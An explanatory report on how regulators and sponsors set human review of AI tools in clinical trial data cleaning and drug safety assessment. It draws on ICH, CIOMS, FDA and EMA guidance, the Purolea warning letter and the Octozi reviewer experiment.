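# Human oversight of AI in clinical trial data management and safety assessment

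## How trial data are checked and drug safety is judged

A clinical trial tests a treatment in people according to a written plan, the protocol. The sponsor is the company or institution responsible for the trial. At each participating hospital or clinic (a site), a clinician called the investigator is responsible for the trial and its participants there. A trial's conclusions about a drug depend on the records that site staff keep of visits, blood tests, other medicines and illnesses. Clinical data management means collecting those records and correcting errors in them, and safety assessment means deciding whether the drug is harming people. Both have long depended on people reading records one at a time. Sponsors now use AI systems for part of that reading, and human oversight is the general term for the ways people stay involved.

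The growing volume of trial data explains much of the interest in AI. Musik, Sasin-Kurowska and Panczyk (2025) report in *Bridging the Past and Future of Clinical Data Management* that the average phase III trial (a large, late-stage trial conducted before applying for approval) collects 3.6 million data points, three times as many as in 2011.

The people involved divide the work largely according to Good Clinical Practice, a standard maintained by the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH). Drug regulators and the pharmaceutical industry use ICH to agree on common technical rules. The main parts of the current version, E6(R3), took effect in the European Union on 23 July 2025, according to the European Medicines Agency's *ICH E6 Good clinical practice*.

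### From a blood test to a locked database

Participant 0417 and all the numbers in her case are fictional. She is 58 and takes her first dose on 6 May in a trial comparing a new cholesterol drug with placebo. On 13 June a routine blood test shows alanine aminotransferase, an enzyme that leaks out of damaged liver cells, at 412 units per litre, where the laboratory's upper limit of normal is 40. The result goes into her medical record as a source record, the original against which any later copy is checked. The investigator reads it, stops the drug and calls her in for more tests. ICH makes a qualified physician on the investigator's team responsible for medical decisions like this one (or, where local rules allow, a dentist or another qualified professional).

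A coordinator at the site then copies the finding into the electronic case report form, the web form through which the sponsor receives its data. She describes the event as "raised liver enzymes" but types the date of onset as 13 April instead of 13 June. The wrong date puts the onset three weeks before the first dose, which would suggest that the drug could hardly have caused the event. The form contains edit checks, which the sponsor's data managers set up before the trial opens to test the data entered. One of them compares each onset date with the date of the first dose. It flags the discrepancy, and the form sends the site a query, a formal request to confirm the date of onset.

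The data manager can probably guess the right month, but she may not enter it herself. Under the ICH guideline, a sponsor should not change data an investigator has entered unless the change is justified and documented and the investigator has agreed to it in advance. So the coordinator checks the source record and corrects the date, and the form's audit trail keeps the old value, the new one, her name and the time. ICH wants each correction attributed to "the person or computerised system" that made it, which would allow software to correct data if it leaves the same trail and has the same support in the source records.

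No edit check in this trial covers the next problem. The form lists co-amoxiclav, an antibiotic, from 2 June, but no infection that would explain it. The medical monitor, the sponsor's physician who reviews participants' data for safety and medical sense, notices this while reading the whole file, and she knows that co-amoxiclav can itself injure the liver. She writes a second query by hand, and the site adds the missing chest infection. *Leveraging AI to Accelerate Clinical Data Cleaning* (Purri, Patel and Deurell, 2025) describes the same split as usual practice, with data managers running programmed checks for basic inconsistencies and medical monitors reviewing narratives, laboratory values and forms patient by patient.

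Site staff describe events in their own words, and where one clinic writes "raised liver enzymes" another writes "hepatic enzymes high". A medical coder assigns both to the same term in MedDRA, the standard medical dictionary for adverse events, so that a later count of liver problems picks up both. (An adverse event is any unfavourable medical occurrence in a participant, whether or not the drug caused it.)

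On 15 June, while the queries about her form are still open, participant 0417 develops jaundice and is admitted to hospital. Admission makes the event serious in the regulatory sense, so the case now also follows a second, faster route. The investigator must report it to the sponsor immediately and include a judgement of whether the drug may have caused it. The sponsor's safety staff turn the report into an individual case safety report, a structured record of suspected harm to one patient, usually in a database separate from the trial's own. *Artificial intelligence in pharmacovigilance* (2025), a consensus report from the Council for International Organizations of Medical Sciences (CIOMS), divides this processing into collection, triage, data entry, quality review, medical assessment and transmission to bodies such as regulators.

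The investigator, who knows the patient, thinks the trial drug may have caused the liver injury. The sponsor's safety physician, who knows the drug, makes her own causality assessment from the timing, the antibiotic, the course of the enzyme values after the last dose and the results of any earlier studies. Regulations specify what happens if the two disagree. She also checks whether the sponsor's reference document for the drug already lists liver injury of this nature and severity. If it does not, the event is a suspected, unexpected and serious reaction, and the sponsor must report it to the regulators on an expedited timetable.

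One case is rarely enough to show whether a drug harms the liver, so medical monitors, biostatisticians and data scientists working for the sponsor also review the accumulating data across participants for odd patterns at particular sites and for safety trends. In a blinded trial, sponsor staff who deal with the sites should not normally know who is taking the drug and who is taking the placebo, but a data monitoring committee of independent experts can usually compare the two groups. If the committee finds serious liver injury in six of 600 participants on the drug and one of 600 on placebo, for example, it may recommend that the sponsor modify or stop the trial. The sponsor decides whether to do so and, under ICH guidance, whether to have such a committee at all.

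After the last visit, the sites answer the remaining queries, each investigator endorses the data from their site, and the data manager locks the database by restricting the right to edit it. This happens before the final analysis and before the sponsor unblinds the trial. Once the treatment groups are known, ICH allows changes to the data only in exceptional circumstances, with the investigator's authorisation and an entry in the audit trail. If the wrong month had still been in the database at that point, the analysis would probably have treated the liver injury as having started before the patient took the drug.

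### Rules, machine learning and language models

Software did part of this work long before the current wave of AI. The check on the onset date is a rule that a person wrote. It gives the same answer every time, and a tester can confirm before the trial opens that it works as intended, as ICH expects for automated entry checks. The European Medicines Agency's *Reflection paper on expectations for electronic source data* (2010) set out what European inspectors expected of electronic case report forms. Robotic process automation is a newer method, in which a software robot logs into the trial database under its own account. Musik and colleagues describe robots that compare serious events in two systems and post queries where the records differ. They group these robots with AI, although comparing two lists requires no machine learning.

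A machine learning algorithm derives its rule from examples instead of having a person write it. An algorithm trained on several years of case report forms, and the queries that data managers raised on them, might learn to score how likely a new entry is to need a query. The score can reflect combinations of values that no data manager would have thought to program. But there is no written rule to inspect, so testers have to measure the model's performance on records it was not trained on.

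Large language models, which learn from very large collections of text, can work with ordinary prose. For example, a model could use participant 0417's hospital discharge letter and medication list to draft the medical monitor's query about the antibiotic, which no edit check can do. However, CIOMS advises particular caution with generative models because their output can vary from one run to the next and they sometimes produce statements that are coherent, convincing and false. Such errors are harder for a reviewer to notice than a blank field or an impossible date.

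CIOMS's definition of AI ranges from explicitly programmed expert rules to deep neural networks, and includes the statistical methods that safety departments have used for decades to spot new drug risks. A sponsor that says it "uses AI" in safety work may therefore mean something quite old, and readers learn little from the claim unless they know which kind of system it is.

### Trials and marketed drugs

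Six liver injuries among 600 people on the drug is a risk of 1 per cent, compared with roughly 0.17 per cent on placebo. This calculation is possible because the sponsor knows who took the drug and for how long, and the protocol requires scheduled blood tests for everyone, whether or not they feel ill.

Once the drug is on sale, both conditions usually fail. Doctors, pharmacists and patients often do not report the harm they suspect. The number of users is also uncertain, so six reports of liver injury might come from six thousand users or from six million. Analysts therefore use counts, proportions of all reports, or reporting rates adjusted for an estimate of how many people took the drug. CIOMS lists all of these among the traditional methods and calls individual case reports a cornerstone of surveillance after approval.

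Much of the evidence on AI in pharmacovigilance (the detection, assessment and prevention of harm from medicines) comes from marketed drugs, probably because they have millions of reports. This evidence only partly applies to trials. CIOMS judges that when software misses some duplicate reports in a very large database, the effect on patient safety is slight or nil, but in the invented trial a single missed duplicate would raise the count of liver injuries from six to seven. CIOMS also names trial cases, along with novel substances and public health emergencies, as a high-risk context for AI. But trial records tend to be more complete and uniform than spontaneous reports, so the same tool might well perform better on them, though it would have to be tested on trial data to find out.

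### Three forms of human oversight

Human-in-the-loop means that a person takes part in each decision before it takes effect. If a language model drafts the query about the antibiotic and a data manager reads the draft, then sends, edits or deletes it, she is in the loop. Human-on-the-loop means that the system acts by itself while people monitor it and check samples of its output. For example, software assigns dictionary terms to adverse events and writes them straight into the database, and a coder reviews a few hundred of them each week. Human-in-command means that people decide whether, where and how to use the system, and can override or withdraw it. A sponsor exercises command when it allows automatic coding but forbids software to propose causality judgements, or when it switches the coding tool off after a bad update.

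A human in command can be combined with a human in the loop or on the loop, and a single system may pass through all three. CIOMS gives the example of an organisation that decides to build a tool (in command), has experts help assemble its reference data and later control its quality (on the loop), and has staff complete each semi-automated task (in the loop).

Sources define the terms for human oversight differently, as CIOMS acknowledges, and its own report describes "human on the loop" in two ways. The chapter on oversight follows the European Commission's ethics guidelines, under which a human on the loop can intervene in the design of a system and monitors its operation. The executive summary describes the term as a machine making a decision, or returning a result, "that is checked by a human". Under the summary's wording, a coding tool could count as human-on-the-loop even if a coder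 approves every suggestion before it enters the database. When a sponsor or vendor uses one of these labels, it is useful to ask how many of the outputs a person sees, and whether she sees them before or after they take effect.

### Recall and precision

How much checking a tool needs depends on how often it is wrong, and it can be wrong in two ways. Suppose software screens 1,000 trial entries, 50 of which contain a real discrepancy.

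| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real discrepancy | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Correct entry | 20 | 930 | 950 |
| Total | 60 | 940 | 1,000 |

Recall is the share of true problems that the software finds, here 40 of 50, or 80 per cent. Precision is the share of flagged items that are true problems, here 40 of 60, or 67 per cent. Errors stay in the data when recall is low, and sites receive queries about correct entries when precision is low. Staff who answer enough of those queries may stop reading them carefully. Accuracy, the share of all entries classified correctly, can be high even when recall and precision are low. The software in the table classifies 97 per cent of entries correctly, but a program that never flagged anything would be correct for 95 per cent.

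Raising recall usually lowers precision. If the data manager lowers the threshold for a flag, the software might find 48 of the 50 discrepancies but also raise 102 false alarms, which takes recall up to 96 per cent and precision down to 32 per cent. The better setting depends on the task. Most physicians would accept many false alarms to avoid missing a possible liver injury, but few would do so for a misspelt medication name. Purri and colleagues, who work for the company that sells the detection software they tested, report recall of 97.5 per cent and precision of 77.2 per cent on a synthetic dataset. The software missed about one discrepancy in 40, and nearly one flag in four was wrong.

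Precision also depends on how common the problem is. Suppose the software from the table is run on cleaner data, with 10 real discrepancies per 1,000 entries instead of 50, and has the same recall and the same rate of false alarms on correct entries. It now finds 8 discrepancies and raises about 21 false alarms, so precision falls from 67 to about 28 per cent. Testers of safety tools constantly face this problem because the events they care about are rare. CIOMS accepts that they may have to add extra positive cases to a test set to have enough to measure, and precision on such a set will normally be higher than in daily use.

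## How much human review regulators require

Drug regulators have only begun to address how much of an AI tool's output a sponsor's staff must read when the tool drafts queries or codes adverse events. Most of what they have published is advice, and much of it concerns other parts of the industry. In April 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) told a small drug manufacturer that an authorised person must clear anything an AI agent produces for its compliance work. (An AI agent is a program, usually built on a language model, that carries out multi-step tasks with little supervision.) Four months earlier, CIOMS had instead matched the amount of review to the level of risk in its pharmacovigilance report.

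### The Purolea letter

Purolea Cosmetics Lab made homeopathic drugs in Livonia, Michigan, including products labelled for shingles and genital herpes. During a three-day inspection in October 2025, FDA investigators found insects, filth and leaves in several areas of the plant. They also found that the company released its products without testing them for microbes. Purolea had used AI agents to write its product specifications, procedures and master production records, which set out how to make each batch. The investigators pointed out that it had shipped drugs without first validating its manufacturing process, which means showing that the process reliably gives a sound product. The company replied that it had not known of this requirement because the AI agent's output had not included it.

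In its subsequent warning letter of 2 April, *Purolea Cosmetics Lab* (2026), the FDA treats this as overreliance on AI. The regulations it cites are much older than AI agents. US rules on current good manufacturing practice require every drug maker to have a quality unit, whose staff have the authority to approve or reject what the factory does. Under 21 CFR 211.22(c), that unit is responsible for approving or rejecting all procedures and specifications that affect a drug's identity, strength, quality and purity. 21 CFR 211.100 requires written production procedures that the unit has reviewed and approved. Both provisions apply regardless of who wrote the first draft, so the quality unit would also have had to approve Purolea's specifications if a consultant had written them. The FDA held that the failure to review the AI-generated documents violated 211.22(c), and it cited 211.100 for the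 missing process validation.

The FDA's instruction for the future goes further. If Purolea resumes production and uses AI to help with compliance, the FDA wrote, "any output or recommendations from an AI agent must be reviewed and cleared" by an authorised member of the quality unit. "Any output" could cover both specifications, which a company approves once and may use for years, and the thousands of small judgements a day made by a program that monitors a filling line. The FDA may not have meant to include such judgements, since the examples in the same sentence are again procedures and specifications.

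In May, Michael Davis, then acting director of the FDA's drug centre, made the narrow reading harder to defend. National Law Review's *FDA Warns Against “Over-Reliance” on AI Pharmaceutical Manufacturing* (2026), citing the trade publication Inside Health Policy, reports that he called AI a legitimate aid in preparing documents but said an expert from the quality unit must review, clear and authorise any output or recommendation "before it can be acted upon". This describes a human in the loop in the strict sense, and it requires the reviewer to be an expert, not just an authorised person. RAPS (2026), the professional society for regulatory affairs, reported in September that Davis now holds the post permanently, so his view carries some weight for the coming years.

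It is less clear how much weight the letter itself deserves. The FDA regards warning letters as informal and advisory, and this one is addressed to a single company. But the regulations behind it bind every company that makes drugs for the US market, and other manufacturers read such letters to learn how inspectors apply the rules. The law firm DLA Piper, in *FDA warning letter highlights risks of using AI in drug manufacturing* (2026), describes this letter as the first to cite a manufacturer for improper reliance on AI in its manufacturing duties. NutraIngredients' *FDA warning letter surrounding herpes products underscores potential misuse of AI* (2026) counts it as the fourth FDA warning letter to mention AI.

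Purolea was also an easy case, because it would have failed its inspection without any AI and nobody there seems to have known the rules well enough to notice what the agent had left out. The letter gives little indication of how the FDA would treat a company that had tested its tool carefully and had experts check a sample of the output. In *FDA warns firm for inappropriate use of AI in drug manufacturing*, Eglovitch (2026) reports an attorney's view that the agency is not against AI as such. Lawyers at Dechert advise companies to document how they validate AI output, define who signs it off, and keep audit trails that show reviewers actively at work. The FDA has not endorsed this advice about what might satisfy an inspector.

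### What it costs to check everything

Lawyers at the firm Epstein Becker Green object in National Law Review that companies buy these tools to save labour, and a duty to review every output cancels some or all of the saving. They suggest instead that a company review less as it validates the tool as more reliable. They add that until the FDA defines acceptable validation and says how much review is enough, quality staff who may be held responsible for a violation have good reason to keep reviewing everything, however well the tool performs. One remedy they consider is a voluntary programme in which the FDA would assess a tool itself, so that manufacturers would not each have to validate it separately.

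The force of the objection depends on how long it takes to check an output compared with doing the work. Suppose a medical coder needs a minute to find the right MedDRA term unaided and 20 seconds to confirm a term that software suggests. For 9,000 reported events, the unaided work takes 150 hours and confirming every suggestion takes 50. Full review still leaves two thirds of the saving in place. (Checking a sample of 300 would take less than two hours, so the sponsor does pay something for full review.)

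A summary of a hospital record is harder to check. If a language model condenses the 40 pages on participant 0417's admission into one paragraph, a safety physician can be sure it omits nothing important only by reading all 40 pages. Full review takes about as much work as writing the summary, so the sponsor gains little from the tool unless someone accepts a less thorough check.

The manufacturing regulations govern how a company makes a drug, including most of the supplies for larger trials, but not how it cleans, codes or medically reviews trial data. The Purolea letter therefore applies to those tasks only by analogy. The analogy is strongest where a rule already makes someone responsible for a judgement. Under the US regulations on investigational drugs (21 CFR 312.32), the sponsor must promptly review all information relevant to the drug's safety and report suspected reactions that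 are serious and unexpected. A sponsor that missed such a report because its software had classified the event as unrelated would be in much the same position as Purolea, having failed to meet a legal duty because it relied on software. The analogy is weaker for the choice between two neighbouring MedDRA terms, because no comparable regulation reserves that choice for a particular official.

### CIOMS: oversight in proportion to risk

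The CIOMS working group first met in May 2022 and published its report on 4 December 2025, according to CIOMS's *Working Group XIV*. During the public consultation, 46 organisations sent more than 1,000 comments, according to slides on the drafting from EMA (the European Medicines Agency). The group's members came from regulators, companies and universities, though their views are not necessarily those of their employers, according to a disclaimer. The report is consensus guidance. CIOMS does not make law, so a company breaks no rule merely by departing from its advice.

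CIOMS starts from the position that some human involvement is always necessary. A company that wants to run any major or supporting pharmacovigilance process without a human in or on the loop should justify this with a risk assessment and have measures in place to reduce the risk. A human on the loop is enough to meet the default, so a sponsor whose software codes adverse events by itself, while a coder checks a sample each week, needs no special justification for having nobody approve each term. That arrangement would not satisfy the FDA's instruction to Purolea.

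The sponsor still has to decide whether a weekly sample is enough, and CIOMS expects it to base that decision on a risk analysis of each AI system. The sponsor first considers whether an error in the decision could seriously harm people and whether the system will run unchecked or together with a person. It then considers the technology itself, how much weight the output carries relative to other information, how likely an error is, and how easily somebody would detect it. Ease of detection matters a good deal in practice. If software assigns "nausea" to an event that was really vomiting, a medical monitor reading the participant's file will probably notice. If it drops a serious event from the queue for medical review, nobody at later stages may ever see the case.

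CIOMS also describes arrangements between full review and sampling, such as having the software handle routine cases and pass difficult ones to a specialist. It wants at least one manual step, with a person fully in control of the final output, where a tool performs worse than people, cases are complex or ambiguous, or the risk is unacceptably high. Even a tool that outperformed people in testing should be monitored afterwards, and when a vendor modifies it, reviewers should focus on samples affected by the change.

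The amount of review can also increase. CIOMS gives the example of an algorithm that sorts cases into serious and non-serious and begins to miss some serious ones. People might then read every case the algorithm labels non-serious until the company understands the fault. The missed cases are in that group, and a person already reviews the cases labeled serious. CIOMS would also allow fewer or lighter checks once a tool has performed well for some time, which bears on whether oversight should be permanent.

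One difficulty with basing oversight on risk is that the reasoning can become circular, because CIOMS also allows a company to take existing oversight into account when it rates the risk. A sponsor could rate a tool as low-risk because a physician reads every output, and later cite the low rating as grounds for removing the physician. The sponsor can avoid this by rating the tool as if nobody were checking it and only then deciding how much checking to add.

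The other difficulty is that the principle sets no numbers. CIOMS chose principles over detailed prescriptions because it expected anything more specific to become outdated as the technology changed. One sponsor may therefore check 2 per cent of its coded terms and another 30 per cent, and both can claim to be following the report. The FDA's instruction is costly to follow, but a quality manager can tell whether she has complied with it. However, a signature on every output does not prove that anyone checked the output. CIOMS also warns that human review does not guarantee accurate output, so the stricter rule may not always be safer.

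### The FDA's risk matrix

The FDA has proposed a graded approach for a different purpose, judging whether an AI model is credible enough to support a regulatory decision. It published the draft framework, *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence To Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025), in January 2025, more than a year before the Purolea letter. The framework covers models that produce information about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality in clinical trials, laboratory studies, manufacturing and surveillance after approval. It excludes drug discovery, as Big Molecule Watch's *FDA publishes its first draft guidance on use of artificial intelligence* (2025) explains, and operational efficiencies that do not affect patient safety, drug quality or the reliability of a study.

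The framework has seven steps, and the first three establish the risk. The sponsor states the question the model will help answer. It then describes the context of use, which covers what the model will do, how people will use the output, and what other information they will have. Third, it rates model influence and decision consequence independently. Model influence is how much the model's output contributes relative to all the other evidence on the question. Decision consequence is how serious the harm would be if the decision were wrong. Model risk increases with either one. In the remaining steps, the sponsor plans how to establish the model's credibility, carries out the plan, documents the results and decides whether the model is adequate for its use.

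In one FDA example, a drug can cause a life-threatening reaction, and all participants in earlier trials stayed in hospital for monitoring after a dose. The sponsor now wants to use a model to identify low-risk participants, who could go home. If the model alone makes this decision, the FDA rates the model risk as high because both the model's influence and the consequence of an error are high. A participant wrongly sent home could have the reaction with no medical staff nearby.

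The same method works for tasks from participant 0417's trial. The ratings in this table are illustrative and do not come from the FDA.

| Task | Model influence | Decision consequence | Model risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software drafts queries about missing information, a data manager reads each draft, and the programmed edit checks still run | Low | Low | Low |
| Software alone decides whether the drug may have caused a serious event, and so whether the regulators receive an expedited report | High | High | High |

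The data manager will probably delete a bad draft query before it reaches the site, and one that gets through wastes a few minutes there. Wrongly deciding that the drug did not cause participant 0417's liver injury could keep the case from regulators while other participants continue to take the drug.

Either task's position on the matrix can change. If the sponsor lets the query software close discrepancies by itself, both the software's influence and the consequence rise, because uncorrected values may then enter the analysis. If the safety physician makes her own causality assessment before consulting the software, the software's influence falls. The consequence stays the same, since a missed drug reaction does the same harm whoever missed it. Human review therefore reduces model risk by reducing the model's influence, but only if the reviewer uses other evidence. A physician who reads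 the software's conclusion and case summary without opening the record adds little, and an honest sponsor would still rate the software's influence as high.

The matrix determines how much evidence a sponsor needs to show that the model works, for instance how demanding the tests should be, but it does not set a share of outputs that a person must read. A high rating could lead a sponsor to test more, have people review more, or both. The framework and the Purolea letter are formally compatible, because the framework concerns evidence for regulatory decisions and the letter concerns a factory's compliance documents, but the attitudes behind them are quite different.

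The framework binds nobody. The FDA marks it "Not for implementation" and describes its contents as non-binding recommendations, and the US health department's guidance database still listed the FDA's text as a draft in July 2026. That same month, Bilodeau (2026), in *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?*, reported that turnover among senior officials had made the pace of the agency's AI plans uncertain. (Anyone looking for a final version should know that the FDA (2026) has since started to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", following an executive order.)

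The FDA's device centre is considering a similar approach. In August 2026 it published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI, summarised by the law firm Mintz in *FDA In Flux* (2026). The paper rates a device by how independently it acts and by the consequences of relying on a wrong output. One option it lists for monitoring a device after approval is for clinicians to review a sample of its output. The paper covers only devices and was meant to gather comments, which were due by 19 October 2026, but parts of the FDA evidently do not regard full review as the only acceptable form of oversight.

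### Good Clinical Practice and computerised systems

The most relevant standard for trial data is ICH's Good Clinical Practice guideline, E6(R3), which has no special rules for AI. Under it, every computerised system in a trial should be fit for its purpose, whether it is a language model or an electronic form. The party responsible for a system has to validate it before use, in proportion to the risk. The effort depends on the system's purpose, the importance of its data, and how far it could affect participants' safety or the reliability of the results. After a change, the responsible party validates the system again to the extent that the risk requires.

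Sponsors that use commercial language models could find this last provision hard to meet. The check on participant 0417's date of onset behaves the same way until someone rewrites it, but a vendor may replace the language model behind a coding tool several times during a three-year trial, and each replacement could affect how the tool codes liver events. A sponsor that cannot find out when the vendor changes the model can hardly show that it has kept the tool validated.

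ICH also wants the sponsor's oversight of a trial to match its complexity and risks. The sponsor may hire a service provider to manage the data or process safety reports, but it keeps ultimate responsibility for the work, even if the provider is an AI vendor. ICH does not set a number or share of machine outputs that people must read. The sponsor decides how much review is appropriate and must be able to defend that decision to an inspector. This is closer to the CIOMS approach than to the one in the Purolea letter.

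E6(R3) is a guideline, but the EU's Clinical Trials Regulation requires sponsors and investigators to follow the principles of good clinical practice and take appropriate account of the ICH guidelines. In the United States, the FDA publishes E6(R3) as non-binding guidance but also has its own binding regulations on trials and electronic records. An inspector in either place could therefore already object to an unvalidated AI tool, even though the AI-specific drafts are not final.

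### European guidance on AI in medicines

EMA's September 2024 reflection paper on AI describes the agency's current thinking and creates no obligations. As CIOMS summarises it, EMA pays particular attention to uses with high patient risk, where the system affects patients' safety, and uses with high regulatory impact, where it substantially affects a regulator's decision. A model that chose a participant's dose would carry high patient risk. One that decided which liver events counted towards the trial's main safety result would have high regulatory impact, even if it ran after every participant had finished the trial. A use can fall into both categories, but a sponsor that considered only the danger to individual patients would miss uses that have only high regulatory impact.

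EMA is stricter about AI in late-stage trials than in routine pharmacovigilance. For a trial meant to support approval, it expects the sponsor to fix the model before anyone opens the data that will test the trial's hypothesis. Otherwise the sponsor could adjust the model, deliberately or not, until the drug looked better. In pharmacovigilance, EMA allows a model that classifies reports to keep learning while in use, provided the company validates it, monitors it and documents its performance. A company may therefore need to switch off the learning in a tool it uses on reports about marketed drugs before using that tool in a late-stage trial.

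On 14 January 2026, EMA and the FDA announced ten common principles for AI in medicine development (notice cited in Pharmaceutical Commerce, 2026). They include human-centric design, a risk-based approach and a clearly defined context of use, all of which already appeared in the agencies' separate papers. The principles are voluntary and too general to specify how many outputs a person should check. Their main value for a sponsor is probably that one well-made risk assessment could serve as a starting point for discussions with both agencies.

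Like the Purolea letter, the most specific European text concerns manufacturing. In July 2025 the European Commission published a draft Annex 22 to the EU's guide on good manufacturing practice, the first part of the guide devoted to AI. The consultation draft had no legal force, and even a final annex would apply to trial data only by analogy. For critical uses, those that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity, the annex would permit only models that stay fixed after training and always give the same output for the same input. It would limit large language models and other generative systems to less critical work, with a qualified person responsible for ensuring that each output is suitable.

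The draft also lets a manufacturer test a model less thoroughly if the model only supports a decision that a person makes. The manufacturer then has to keep records of the human review, and depending on how critical the process is, a person may have to check every output. This resembles the sliding scale that the lawyers in National Law Review asked the FDA for. The less a company tests a tool before using it, the more of the output it has to review afterwards. For a sponsor, the same logic would suggest that a coder needs to approve every term from a new coding tool, at least until the sponsor has tested the tool on its own data.

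### Whether the EU AI Act applies

The EU AI Act, unlike the guidance from EMA and CIOMS, is binding law written specifically for AI. Article 14 covers human oversight, but it applies only to systems that the Act classifies as high-risk. A system can be high-risk because it is, or is part of, a regulated product that an outside body must assess before sale, as with many medical devices. It can also be high-risk because its use is on a list in the Act that covers areas such as recruitment, education and policing.

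Data cleaning, MedDRA coding and the processing of safety reports are not on that list. Tools for these tasks are not normally medical devices either, since they organise trial information and do not diagnose or treat anyone. Article 14 therefore probably does not apply to most of them. But a program that read participant 0417's enzyme values and advised the investigator to stop the drug may well count as a device, because it would guide the treatment of an individual patient. The Act also exempts systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research, though it is debatable whether this covers a commercial product that many sponsors use to prepare data for regulators. CIOMS advises companies to assess each system separately, with legal advice where appropriate. The duties for high-risk systems are among the last parts of the Act to take effect.

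Even where Article 14 applies, it does not require a person to approve every output. The provider has to design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, remain aware of automation bias (the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny), disregard or override its output, and stop it. These measures should be proportionate to the system's risk, autonomy and context of use. The article requires people, generally two, to confirm each result only for systems that identify individuals remotely from biometric data such as their faces.

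## The Octozi experiment on finding data discrepancies

The guidance on trial data lets sponsors decide how much of an AI tool's output people should check, so sponsors need evidence of how well such tools work when their staff use them. For data cleaning, the most detailed evidence comes from a 2025 experiment with Octozi, a platform that combines large language models with programmed rules. Purri and colleagues, who work for the company, also called Octozi, report that ten experienced reviewers correctly cleaned six times as much data with the platform as without it, and made far fewer errors. The experiment tested only part of the work, because the sponsor still has to resolve each discrepancy with the trial site.

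### From detection to a closed query

| Step | What fixed rules do | What a language model can add |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting the discrepancy | Find blanks, values out of range and impossible dates | Compare free text with other entries |
| Judging its clinical importance | Apply priorities that people set in advance | Rank flags by their likely medical importance |
| Wording the query | Send a standard text | Draft a question about the particular case |
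| Accepting the site's answer | Run the check again on the new value | Compare a written explanation with the rest of the file |
| Closing the query | Close it when the new value passes | Propose closing it when the explanation seems sufficient |

Fixed rules already raise most queries. Drug Discovery and Development, a trade publication, describes a study in which people raised 7,560 of 21,103 queries, or 36 per cent. Goyal, Strom and colleagues collected 25,989 queries from thirteen studies, and only 6,527 remained after they removed the automated and cancelled ones. Rules work well for discrepancies that somebody foresaw and could express as a comparison between fields. A language model can also read descriptions, so it could flag an event recorded as "mild" but described as severe nausea with a hospital stay.

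Not every discrepancy needs a query. Nadolny, Celingant and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-based Clinical Data Management*, a draft chapter of good practice for data managers, argue that aiming for perfect data may be neither realistic nor necessary, and they would concentrate on errors that could meaningfully affect participants' protection or the reliability of the results. *Statistical Considerations for Trials in Adjuvant Treatment of Colorectal Cancer* supports this view, since random errors hardly bias the results of a sufficiently large randomised trial. In participant 0417's file, a two-centimetre error in height makes no difference, but the wrong month of onset could hide a drug reaction. Software can rank these two errors, but the sponsor's staff have to decide which data matter most in each trial.

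When a language model drafts a query, such as the one about participant 0417's antibiotic, it can produce a leading question. If the draft asks the coordinator to confirm that the participant had a chest infection, a busy coordinator may simply agree. EMA's *Guideline on computerised systems and electronic data in clinical trials* (2023) warns that edit checks should not cause bias, and the same concern applies to leading queries.

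When the site corrects a value, the form can check the new one and close the query automatically. When the site writes an explanation instead, someone has to decide whether a reply such as "confirmed with the hospital" settles the matter. A wrong decision is easy to overlook because a closed query disappears from the data manager's list of open work.

None of these steps allows software to correct the data by itself. The investigator has to agree to any change the sponsor makes, and the EMA guideline applies this rule to automatic changes too. An investigator could perhaps agree in advance to a few narrow automatic corrections, such as converting a weight from pounds to kilograms where the unit is clear.

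*Agentic Data Cleaning Without a Clean Reference* (2026) describes experiments with agents that repair data in several kinds of dataset, including electronic health records. The more elaborate agent configurations write reversible scripts and follow a conservative repair policy. The instructions for health records also call for control of high-risk repairs and referral to a human reviewer. In a trial, that reviewer would need the investigator's authority as well as skill at spotting errors.

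### Ten reviewers and 30 minutes per method

Purri and colleagues recruited ten people with at least two years' experience in medical data review and some familiarity with cancer trials. They built the test data from a real phase III cancer trial with more than 150 participants. To keep the trial participants anonymous, the team drew adverse events, medicines, procedures and medical histories at random and combined them into artificial patients. Experts then edited each patient's record to make medical sense, and the team adjusted laboratory values to match, so that, for example, a patient with anaemia had low haemoglobin.

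The team introduced discrepancies into 10 per cent of the data points. Interviews with three senior clinical scientists and medical monitors had produced six common types:

- a medicine that does not suit the adverse event it is supposed to treat
- a medicine whose timing does not fit that of the event
- a severity score that contradicts the description of the event
- a mismatched change of dose
- an incorrect causality assessment
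- an adverse event without supporting data

Each reviewer had a ten-minute briefing and then reviewed data in a spreadsheet for 30 minutes. They then learned to use Octozi and spent 30 minutes using it on another dataset of similar complexity. Octozi gathered each patient's data on one screen, summarised the medical context, marked suspected discrepancies and suggested text for queries. The reviewers could change or reject its suggestions, so they oversaw the discrepancies it flagged.

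The reviewers correctly handled an average of 3.4 data points each with the spreadsheet and 20.5 with Octozi, or 6.03 times as many. The error rate fell from 54.67 to 8.48 per cent. Every reviewer improved, by a factor of between 3.7 and 15. The lowest number of correct results with Octozi was seven, one more than the highest with the spreadsheet.

### What the sixfold gain consists of

The counts behind these results can be calculated from the published totals and rates. In the spreadsheet condition, the reviewers classified 34 of 75 entries correctly (45.3 per cent) and raised 36 false flags. Their precision was 44.6 per cent, so they must have raised 29 correct flags. The other ten entries were five clean ones that they correctly passed and five discrepancies that they missed. The same method gives the counts for Octozi.

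| | Spreadsheet | Octozi |
|---|---|---|
| Discrepancies flagged | 29 | 96 |
| Clean entries flagged | 36 | 7 |
| Discrepancies missed | 5 | 12 |
| Clean entries passed | 5 | 109 |
| Total | 75 | 224 |

With Octozi, the reviewers classified three times as many entries and got twice as large a share of them right. The sixfold gain combines these two improvements, so a sponsor should not expect its staff to read six times as many entries and also make fewer errors. The company's cost calculation assumes that reviewers will need a third of the usual hours. The company calls this estimate conservative because three is half of 6.03, but the number of entries reviewed only tripled in the experiment.

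Most of the reduction in errors came from fewer false flags. False flags take up site staff's time and cost money, about $200 per manual query according to Drug Discovery and Development. Missed discrepancies are usually worse for safety, but Octozi made less difference to them. Reviewers missed 5 of 34 discrepancies (15 per cent) with the spreadsheet and 12 of 108 (11 per cent) with Octozi.

The spreadsheet results are suspiciously poor. The reviewers flagged 65 of the 75 entries, and 45 per cent of the flagged entries contained a discrepancy. Half of the ten entries they passed also contained one. They would have done about as well by flagging everything, which is hard to believe of people with years of experience. More likely, they skimmed many clean rows without recording a decision, and the count excludes those rows.

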